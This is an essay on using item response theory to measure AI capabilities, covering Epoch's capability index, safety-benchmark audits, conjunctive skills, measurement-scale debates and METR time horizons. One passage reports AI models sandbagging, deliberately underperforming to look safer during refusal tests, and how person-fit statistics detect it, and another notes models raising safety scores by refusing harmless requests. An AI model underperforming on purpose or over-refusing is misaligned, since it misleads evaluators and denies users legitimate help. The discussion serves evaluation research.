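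Guessing reduces the information an item gives about a model, especially a weak one. Under the formula that Jin and colleagues use, a four-option item with *a* = 1 gives 0.15 units of information when ability equals difficulty, compared with 0.25 for an item that cannot be guessed. When ability is 2 units below difficulty, the four-option item gives only about a quarter as much information as the unguessable one. This is a drawback for an alert meant to detect the first signs of an ability. Open-ended questions would detect them better, if testers can score the answers reliably.

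### Equal accuracy, different ability

Setting ℓ′(θ) to zero gives Σ *ax* = Σ *aP*. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate therefore depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items passed, so two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different estimates.

Suppose a test has ten items with *a* = 2 and ten with *a* = 0.5, all with *b* = 0. Model A passes eight of the first kind and four of the second, while model B passes four of the first kind and eight of the second. Both score 12 out of 20. Weighting each pass by its item's *a* gives A 18 and B 12, so A's estimated ability is 0.57 and B's is −0.05. In the Rasch model, where all the weights are equal, both would have an estimated ability of 0.41.

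Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that percent correct also involves a theory of capability, because averaging the results treats every question as equally informative. An item response model replaces that assumption with others, so they want evaluators to state which theory they are using.

In a test of dangerous ability, an item's weight may not match its importance to the threat. An item has high discrimination if the models that pass it also tend to do well on the rest of the test. Suppose a test has 95 questions on textbook biology and 5 on rare practical knowledge. If success on the 5 has little to do with success on the 95, the 5 will have low discrimination and barely affect the estimated ability, even if they are the best evidence of danger. A developer can avoid this by estimating a separate ability for the rare items, but needs more than five of them to estimate it precisely.

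### From exam questions to whole benchmarks

The research organization Epoch AI applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. The expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The slope plays the role of discrimination. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability.

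Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability can therefore look gradual on WeirdML and sudden on ARC-AGI.

The curve also lets us compare models that took different tests. Suppose all slopes are 1 and benchmark X has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1. B also scores 50% on benchmark Y, which means Y's difficulty is 1. Model C takes only Y and scores 73%, so its capability is 2. A and C have no test in common, but B's results on both tests put them on the same scale, where C is 2 units above A.

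Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the parameters that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They fixed the zero and unit of the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

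The current version estimates a range of plausible values for every parameter and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These two scores are fixed by convention, so they have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. A model needs at least four normalized scores between 10% and 90% to be included. This requirement fits the formula for test information, which implies that scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability.

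Epoch AI warns that a model's value on the index may shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed, because Epoch refits all the data together. If a developer set a cut score on such an index, a model just below the cut could cross it without anyone testing it again, unless the developer froze one version of the index.

Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are also unreliable. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates difficulty, because few models do well on a new benchmark, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. If so, a developer who set the cut at the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark for a dangerous capability would set it too high and get the warning late.

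The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. This is a defect by the standard of non-arbitrariness, and fitting individual questions instead of whole benchmarks would largely remove it. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

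A single number can also hide strengths in particular fields. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most generations of Anthropic's models. Epoch AI notes that highly specialized models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their domain. A model trained mainly on biology could therefore be dangerous without a high ECI score.

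Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cyber version adds 34 cyber benchmarks because the general index contains almost none. For each field, Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates the models' capabilities from that field's scores alone. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as in the general index, which makes every field's index rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The cyber index can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level, but not whether hacking ability has been growing faster than general capability over the long term.

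### Two studies of safety benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published a study of up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. On most of the benchmarks, a model passes by refusing a harmful request. On OR-Bench-Hard, it passes by answering a harmless request that looks harmful, and on TruthfulQA, by giving a true answer.

The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, then looked for common factors behind the eight ability estimates, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found almost no correlation between the first two (0.01). Models that did well on two of the main refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard,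 with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, so a model can raise its score on some safety tests by refusing more requests of all kinds.

The study also used test information to shorten the benchmarks. In adaptive testing, a computer picks the most informative question for the model's current estimated ability, then updates the estimate after each answer. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way, or 1–3% of the benchmark, estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. They also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

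With just 50 questions, however, random selection estimated the score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. Choosing questions carefully is most valuable when each one is expensive, as with an $85 attempt at a simulated network attack. But testers must first know how difficult and discriminating each task is. That requires results from many models, which are hardest to get when the tasks are expensive.

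In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit published in October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined whether a refusal score measures a single thing. They began with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. They analyzed the fourth, HarmBench, which had an average pass rate of 67%, using the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. About half of the items are direct harmful requests, a quarter put the request in a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

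The researchers fitted different item response models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what happened. The best model with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322, while a model with a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request scored 0.258. The difference is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual result from 72% to 77%. Using seven abilities, one for each subject area, improved the log-loss only slightly, to 0.255.

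Copyright was the most distinct of the three abilities, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorized it. But even without the copyright items, two abilities predicted better than one (log-loss of 0.278 versus 0.293). The audit is therefore good evidence against a single refusal ability, but it doesn't establish how many there are.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If one ability explained all the results, models with the same estimated ability should have been equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company made them, but 13 items showed a difference between the companies. When the researchers compared models with similar abilities on the same kind of request, only one item did. Much of the apparent difference may therefore have come from combining different behaviors in one score, although the researchers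 caution that the narrower comparison could also have hidden real differences.

### From refusing to being able

Both studies mainly measure how AI models choose to behave, while a capability threshold is about what they can do. A model that could design a weapon but always refuses would do well on HarmBench. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* why capabilities and tendencies need different curves. More capability always makes success more likely, so they use a rising curve for it. A tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a high chance of success only within a band. OR-Bench-Hard penalizes the excessive caution that the other refusal benchmarks reward.

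The methods also apply to dangerous capability, including the formula for test information, the need for priors and the check on whether one ability is enough. The rising curve suits capability better than it suits refusal. But the three factors, the item difficulties and the savings from shorter tests are findings about refusal and truthfulness, so testers would have to establish the equivalents for dangerous tasks separately.

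The knowledge test by Jin and colleagues is closer to what is needed for setting a threshold. They gave 12 commercial models 3,773 biology and chemistry questions and fitted a one-parameter item response model that allows for guessing. In chemistry, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 44.0% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 79.5%, a difference of 5.3 logits in estimated ability. Knowledge correlated only weakly to moderately with how well models resisted attempts to make them help, so a refusal score is a poor substitute for a knowledge test.

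However, only 304 of the questions concerned specific hazards, and the rest covered the science that someone would need to learn first. The models ranked similarly on those 304 questions and on the full set (a correlation of 0.93), but DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly replaced GPT-5.5 at the top, which could be due to chance. The estimated ability therefore mostly measures general scientific knowledge. Thousands of questions make that measure precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how the knowledge relates to making a weapon.

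### Skills that add and skills that multiply

If a task draws on two skills, the item response model has to specify how they combine. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other:

*P* = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*),

where *d* is the difficulty of the task. In a conjunctive model (many researchers say "non-compensatory"), success requires both, so their probabilities multiply:

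*P* = σ(*a*₁(θ₁ − *b*₁)) × σ(*a*₂(θ₂ − *b*₂)).

Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of solving *x*/5 + 3/10 = 2*x*, which requires knowing about both fractions and equations. Many harmful tasks also require all of the skills involved. The formula *p*^*L* for a task with *L* steps has the same structure, because the task fails if any step fails.

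Suppose a task requires scientific knowledge and practical troubleshooting, with every *a* equal to 1 and every difficulty equal to 0. Four AI models have these chances of success:

| Knowledge | Troubleshooting | Compensatory model | Conjunctive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | −3 | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | −3 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 48% |

The second AI model in the table could gain 3 units in either knowledge or troubleshooting. Under the compensatory model, either gain raises the chance of success by the same amount. Under the conjunctive model, the knowledge gain barely changes the chance of success, while the troubleshooting gain raises it from 5% to 48%. In that case, a developer who tracked only the sum of the two skills could not tell a harmless improvement from a dangerous one.

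Fitting a compensatory model to conjunctive tasks also distorts the estimated skills. Tamano and colleagues show that it underestimates the stronger skill of test takers who are strong in one skill and weak in the other, and slightly overestimates both skills of test takers near the middle. An AI model with excellent knowledge but poor troubleshooting would thus appear to know less than it does. If the next version fixed the weakness, it could gain the dangerous ability sooner than the estimates had suggested.

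*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared compensatory and conjunctive models on 1,040 planning problems. The researchers tested open AI models with at most 27 billion parameters, with and without step-by-step reasoning. An item response model with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.357 on held-out results. Using two compensatory abilities barely improved this, to 0.353, but using two conjunctive abilities reduced it to 0.325. The first conjunctive ability, judging which actions are possible and what they immediately lead to, improved with model size and reasoning. The second, working out which goals are reachable at all, hardly improved. An average over the problems would have hidden this weakness. It is unclear whether larger AI models share it.

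Jo and Wilson describe simpler models in which a test taker either has a skill or lacks it. An item can require all of its skills or any one of them. Each item also has one probability that a test taker with the required skills fails, and another that a test taker without them passes. Dangerous projects often combine the two rules, with several necessary stages and more than one way to complete some of them. A test that requires every skill underestimates the danger if it omits a route, as the milestone method did when agents found solutions that its designers had not included.

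When a dangerous capability requires several skills, a developer can estimate a model's ability in each one separately. The model crosses the threshold when it reaches the cut score for every skill, and the developer gets an alert when it reaches all but one. This method needs enough test items for every skill, including the rare ones.

### When AI models make poor test takers

An item response model treats its test takers as independent, but AI models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they tend to pass and fail the same items. Suppose 80 models come in groups of four, and results on an item have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The 80 models then estimate the item's pass rate only about as precisely as 24 independent models would. Stewart and colleagues warn that this clustering may have exaggerated the differences they found between companies.

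Having few models also limits which curve testers can fit. With only 12 models, Jin and colleagues gave all 3,773 items the same discrimination, because they could not have reliably estimated a separate value for each item. A new frontier model may also be stronger than all the models that testers used to estimate the item parameters. Its ability estimate then depends on a part of the curve with little or no data.

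The standard error covers only chance variation in which items a model passes, and it assumes that the curve is right and that results on different items are independent once ability is taken into account. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models systematically violate such assumptions, because changes in wording, format or settings shift their performance in non-random ways. If all the questions in a test share a format that a model handles badly, adding more such questions shrinks the standard error without making the estimate more accurate.

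Contaminated items, which a model has seen during training, cause a similar error. Suppose a model with θ = 0 takes 100 items with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. It should pass about 12. If it has memorized the answers to 20 of them, it should pass about 29, and its estimated ability rises to 1.1. The standard error is still only 0.22, so the wrong estimate looks precise.

Replacing the items reduces contamination but makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. To keep abilities on the same scale, Jin and colleagues propose keeping a fixed set of old items as anchors and using them to estimate the difficulty of the new ones. They have tested this only on simulated data. The anchors have also been in use longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If newer models have memorized them, the new items will seem harder than they are, and the models will seem more able than they are.

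Item response models can also help testers notice sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a test taker's pattern of results is at its estimated ability. Failing many easy items while passing hard ones, for example, is suspicious even if the total score looks normal. An AI system that does uniformly worse may look like a weaker system, so testers also need to compare its estimated ability with earlier estimates.

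Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both checks on models that had been given a simple instruction to appear safer by behaving with unusual caution during a test of refusals. Together, the checks detected most cases, but the researchers did not test models trained to avoid detection or models hiding a capability. An ordinary pattern of results is therefore weak evidence that a model is trying its best. If the pattern is suspicious, evaluators have good reason to test the model again with stronger elicitation rather than accept a low score as proof that it is below a threshold.

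## Whether latent ability has equal intervals

Suppose an item response model puts three successive AI models at θ = 0, 1 and 2. Progress was steady only if the step from 0 to 1 represents as much ability as the step from 1 to 2. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether human test scores support such comparisons. The same argument now applies to the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024.

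### A unit that is the same on every item

The Rasch model gives the best case for equal intervals. In it, the log-odds of passing an item are the test taker's ability θ minus the item's difficulty *b*. When we compare two test takers on the same item, *b* cancels out, so a test taker who is 1 unit ahead has 2.7 times the odds of passing any given item. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on which items they took, a property psychometricians call specific objectivity.

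Rasch's followers treat the property as a requirement a test must meet. According to *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), if the data don't fit the Rasch model, the designers should revise the test and keep the model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same approach to evaluating language models, where the scale has to work the same way whichever raters, comments and survey items produced the data. Developers who report only the number of correct answers may be relying on the Rasch model without knowing it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that if the total score contains all the information about ability, the Rasch model must have generated the data.

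Chess ratings have a similar unit, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. An extra 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 against any opponent.

However, equal factors in the odds need not be equal amounts of ability. We could replace θ with a "strength" of *e*^θ and write the chance of passing as strength/(strength + *e*^*b*). The three models would then have strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and progress would accelerate. Every prediction would stay the same, so we can't use the Rasch model to decide whether θ or strength is the ability.

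### Getting intervals from order alone

The Rasch argument also assumes that the curve is logistic. Additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, offers a way to establish intervals without knowing the curve.

Suppose model A passes an easy item exactly as often as model B passes a hard one. B's advantage in ability over A then equals the gap in difficulty between the items. If B passes the easy item exactly as often as model C passes the hard one, C's advantage over B equals the same gap. The steps in ability from A to B and from B to C are therefore equal, whatever the shape of the item response curve.

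This reasoning works only if ability and difficulty really do combine by subtraction, and the theory's axioms spell out what that requires. One axiom, independence, says that if a model does better than another on one item, it does at least as well on all of them, and that an item that is easier for one model is never harder for another. Another axiom, double cancellation, says that gaps must add up consistently. These pass rates satisfy independence but violate double cancellation:

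| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Model B | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| Model C | 60% | 70% | 90% |

A passes the medium item more often than B passes the hard one (30% against 25%), so the difficulty gap between those items is larger than the ability gap between A and B. B passes the easy item more often than C passes the medium one (80% against 70%), so the difficulty gap between those items is larger than the ability gap between B and C. Together, these imply that the difficulty gap between the easy and hard items is larger than the ability gap between A and C, so A should pass the easy item more often than C passes the hard one. But A passes the easy item 50% of the time, and C passes the hard one 60% of the time. No set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever rising curve the items share.

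There are two more technical axioms. Solvability says, roughly, that for any gap in difficulty there is a gap in ability that exactly offsets it. The Archimedean axiom says that enough small steps always add up to more than any large one. If all the axioms hold, the abilities are fixed except for the zero and the unit, which makes the scale an interval scale in Stevens's sense. (The strengths satisfy the axioms too, with division in place of subtraction, so even here the choice between θ and *e*^θ remains a convention.)

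Testers can check independence and double cancellation if they can measure pass rates over repeated attempts. This is difficult with people, who remember an item after the first attempt, but easier with AI models, which testers can reset. With 400 attempts for each pair of model and item, the difference between 50% and 60% in the table would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the violation.

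But the items need intermediate pass rates. METR's data showed that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, and we can learn little about the size of any gap from a table full of 0% and 100% pass rates. We also can't prove solvability or the Archimedean axiom from a finite table, so passing the test would support equal intervals but not prove them.

### When items have different slopes

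Many AI tests would fail the independence axiom because their items differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within safety benchmarks. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. A model at θ = 1 passes the first 88% of the time and the second 62%, so the first is easier for it. At θ = −1, the rates are 12% and 38%, so the first is harder. The order reverses because one unit of ability raises the log-odds of passing by 2 on the first item and by only 0.5 on the second.

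A developer could follow the Rasch tradition and keep only items with similar slopes. This might remove the items most relevant to the danger, since those items may not have typical slopes. Lewis adds that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. If one model outscores another on a coding benchmark 99.9% of the time, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, but the first model isn't 1,000 times better at programming.

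If the developer keeps items with different slopes, the intervals depend on the assumption that every item's curve has the same shape once we shift and stretch it. The ECI makes this assumption about whole benchmarks, using the logistic curve.

Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a clipped line, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, and the logistic curve explained 86.4%. The logistic curve did slightly better on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for comparing models. Both criteria penalize extra parameters, but each version had 253, so AIC and BIC amount to a single comparison of fit.

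Whether progress appears to be speeding up can depend on which curve is used. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 85% on a benchmark. On the clipped line, the second gain in ability is a quarter smaller than the first (15 points after 20). On the logistic curve, it is about 5% larger (0.89 after 0.85), because the same increase in score requires a larger increase in ability near the top of the curve.

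More data could in principle show which curve is right. Something similar happened in chess, where rating systems switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But the two curves are hard to tell apart except at the extremes. When scaled to match in the middle, they never differ by more than about 1 percentage point. When ability is 6 logits above an item's difficulty, though, the logistic curve predicts one failure in about 400 attempts and the normal curve one in about 4,700. AI benchmarks rarely have enough reliable data at the extremes to show which is right.

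Lewis considers the choice of one common curve a relatively minor problem for the ECI, because replacing the scores with ranks hardly changes the overall picture (the correlation between the two is about 0.97). This correlation is reassuring about the broad trend but not about changes in its speed, because even a straight line and a line whose slope doubles halfway along have a correlation of 0.99.

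The more serious problem is the assumption that all the curves have the same shape. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should share one. If each item's curve can have its own shape, any increasing transformation of θ fits the data equally well, as long as the curves change to match. Mokken models assume only that the chance of passing never falls as ability rises. Developers can then use items that a Rasch analyst would have to discard, but the resulting scale only ranks AI models and doesn't measure the intervals between them.

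### Michell's paradox

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued that even the Rasch model doesn't establish intervals. Suppose the items in a test become more and more discriminating until every AI model whose ability is above an item's difficulty passes it and every model below fails. The results then form a Guttman scale. A model that passes the seven easiest items is more able than one that passes six, but the results don't show how far apart the items are. *TopicResponse* (2016) describes the Rasch model as the random counterpart of a Guttman scale, and attributes its interval scale to its model of error. Michell finds this paradoxical, because removing the error should improve the measurement but instead destroys the intervals.

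Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, reply that the paradox comes from mixing up formal models, ideas about how people answer items, and the data they produce. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that the paradox is genuine. Lewis suggests avoiding it by denying that a perfectly discriminating item is a better instrument. Such an item shows only whether a model is above or below one point, while a pass rate of 70% also shows how far above. But this solution works only if the randomness comes from the ability itself and not from unrelated noise.

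That condition is a difficulty for AI tests because testers control part of the randomness. Most language models have a setting called temperature, which determines how often the model picks something other than its most probable next token. Lowering it can raise a pass rate from 70% to nearly 100%. The log-odds then rise a lot, though the model's weights are the same. To compare log-odds between models, a developer therefore has to fix such settings, and the size of the unit depends partly on the values chosen.

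We can establish equal intervals for physical quantities such as weight. A perfect balance shows only which of two objects is heavier, but we can put two objects in one pan and find that together they balance a third. *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* discusses Günter Trendler's argument, based on classical measurement theory, that fundamental measurement requires physical addition of this kind. We can't physically add two abilities. *Conjoint measurement underdone* (2019) replies to Trendler that researchers can still use conjoint measurement to investigate the structure of psychological attributes.

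### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Michell's wider complaint is that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities instead of testing whether they are. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, notes that Otto Hölder published axioms for quantities in 1901, three years before the Charles Spearman paper that some regard as the start of psychometrics. The field then developed without checking whether its attributes satisfied any such axioms. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* reports his 2002 conclusion that no area of traditional psychometrics had yet produced evidence that they did. Michell (2004) also objects that the case for treating item response models as measurement depends entirely on an assumption about the distribution of errors, which he calls the models' weakest part.

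Psychometricians reply that they routinely test these models against data, and so test whether ability is a quantity, though only in combination with the models' other assumptions. Andrew Kyngdon disputes the strongest version of the claim, that the Rasch model is a form of conjoint measurement, arguing that the model doesn't relate numbers to a genuine system of observations. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint measurement scale, but argues that in principle it could.

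Michell seems right about current AI indexes, because their good fit is weak evidence for equal intervals when a clipped line fits about as well as the logistic curve. The psychometricians are right that the hypothesis of equal intervals is testable, since a clear violation of double cancellation would count against it under any shared curve. AI developers are better placed to run that test than psychologists ever were.

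### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of speed in their index by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models over time. In April 2024, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. With data from before 2023 included, the ratio was about 1.7. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected if the ratio exceeded 2, so they narrowly failed to detect one. The rule also produced false alarms 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data with no acceleration.

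Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the ECI with models up to December 2025. Growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the change again in April 2024. The ratio of the two rates was 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Two lines fitted better than one after allowing for the extra parameters, and they had a better AIC in 90% of resampled datasets. But the lines were fitted to only 17 record-setting models, and the scores of the older ones are very uncertain (GPT-4's interval is 115 to 133). The analysis did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

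Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the most thorough evidence. It fitted eight kinds of trend to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later data. Three of the four measures accelerated. These were the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that models can complete), the ECI, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, a test of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to models trained to reason step by step and to other models, with the reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI interpolated between releases, so more frequent releases don't explain it.

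Lewis suggests that changes in the benchmarks could have produced the apparent acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. An index fitted to them may have shifted toward measuring those skills.

As a simplified example, suppose knowledge improves by 1 unit a year and reasoning by 3, both at constant rates. If the early benchmarks weight knowledge at three quarters and reasoning at one quarter, the index rises by 1.5 units a year. If the later benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 2.5. The slope ratio is 1.67, though neither skill has accelerated.

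Lewis finds some signs of such a shift. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the fitting adjustment that shrinks all slopes toward zero. Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope. The time horizon combines an easy set of tasks with a harder one, and its growth speeds up near the point where models finish the easy set. If such a shift occurred, the measures that agree on an acceleration in 2024 may share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

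Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, in which case the item response model may have corrected for them properly. Older and harder benchmarks may only seem to have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them score near the top or the bottom. An obvious check would be to refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone. Lewis did not do this because the data are already so sparse that a real acceleration might disappear as well.

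The acceleration in the mathematics index is also evidence against a purely artificial explanation. A shift from general knowledge to reasoning can't easily explain an acceleration within a single subject, although the mix of mathematics questions may have changed too. Epoch AI limits its finding to mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Models probably did start improving faster in those areas. The claim that general capability began improving 85% faster is much stronger, because it requires both a stable mix of skills and equal intervals.

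The trend in ECI scores depends on the scale's intervals. Suppose we divide the part of each score above 127, roughly the best model's score in April 2024, by 1.85. Every model would keep its rank, but the trend would become a steady 8.3 points a year. To predict the same benchmark results, every benchmark's curve would have to become steeper at 127, which would be an odd coincidence. The original scale is therefore preferable because it is simpler, but a gentler transformation would be harder to rule out.

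People's impressions don't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was almost twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many users found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that this mismatch may be due to sparse data on the older models or to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps are artifacts of the statistical model's assumptions.

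### Threshold rules with and without equal intervals

A cut score on one fixed ability scale doesn't need equal intervals. If the cut is θ = 2 and a developer switches to strengths, the cut becomes 7.4 and the same models stay above it. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* makes a related point about human tests, that decisions based on them are often binary and don't need finely graded scales, though they still have to be precise.

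Other rules can give a different verdict after the same switch:

| Rule | Using θ | Using strength, *e*^θ |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a model at θ = 1.2 if it is within one step of the cut at 2, where a step is the gain from θ = 0 to θ = 1 | Flagged: the alert is at 1 | Not flagged: the model is at 3.3 and the alert at 5.7 |
| Flag a model with abilities of 0 in biology and 1.8 in chemistry if its average reaches a cut of θ = 1 | Not flagged: the average is 0.9 | Flagged: the average is 3.5 and the cut 2.7 |
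| Flag a slope ratio of at least 2 when yearly models are at θ = 0, 1 and 2 | Not flagged: the ratio is 1 | Flagged: the ratio is 2.7 |

An alert threshold at a stated value of θ is as safe as any other cut. The developer assumes equal intervals when justifying that value by saying it leaves a certain amount of progress, and so of lead time, before the capability threshold.

Even a simple cutoff is safe only if the scale stays fixed. Refitting with a different curve can change how much each item counts toward the estimate as well as relabel the abilities, so a model near the cutoff may end up on the other side. The estimates also depend strongly on which AI systems and benchmarks went into the fit, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A developer can fix the scale by freezing the items and their parameters,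 but this works only until models saturate the items. Someone then has to link harder items to the old scale. Schools do this when they put tests for different ages on one scale. Lewis describes the results as notoriously dependent on method, with children's progress appearing to speed up or slow down depending on how the testers link the tests.

Rules based on slope ratios are the most fragile of these, and they matter because Anthropic tracks the trend in its own capability index. With a cut of 1.8, a developer would have declared an acceleration from Ho and colleagues' main estimate (1.95) but not from the one that included older data (1.7). The later estimate of 1.85 would also have crossed the cut, but its interval extends far to either side. A developer using such a rule should at least recalculate the ratio with several plausible curves and benchmark sets, and act on the verdict only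 if it stays the same.

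## Scales anchored to human time, human experts and task demands

Safety frameworks describe AI capability in relation to people, with phrases such as "equivalent to an entry-level researcher", but an ability of θ = 2 or an ECI score of 150 describes a model only in relation to other models and the tests they took. To connect these scores to the frameworks' descriptions, researchers label each task with a property they can determine without AI results, such as how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

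Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this capability anchoring and describe it in three steps. Testers first estimate task difficulty and model ability from passes and failures. They then fit a curve relating difficulty to the label. Finally, they find the label at which a model has an even chance of success and report it in place of θ. For example, if 10-hour tasks have an average difficulty of 2, a model with θ = 2 gets a score of 10 hours.

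### Reading horizons from a curve

METR's time horizon is the best-known scale of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%. This is the two-parameter model with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty, except that METR measures difficulty by timing people instead of inferring it from AI results.

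METR times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have these chances:

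| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 64% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 36% |
| 25 hours | 20% |

The model's 80% horizon is one hour. Its 99% horizon would be about a minute and a half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this accurately would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one slope for all models generally predicts new results better than fitting a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so reporting both adds no information.

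A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The figures for November 2026

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

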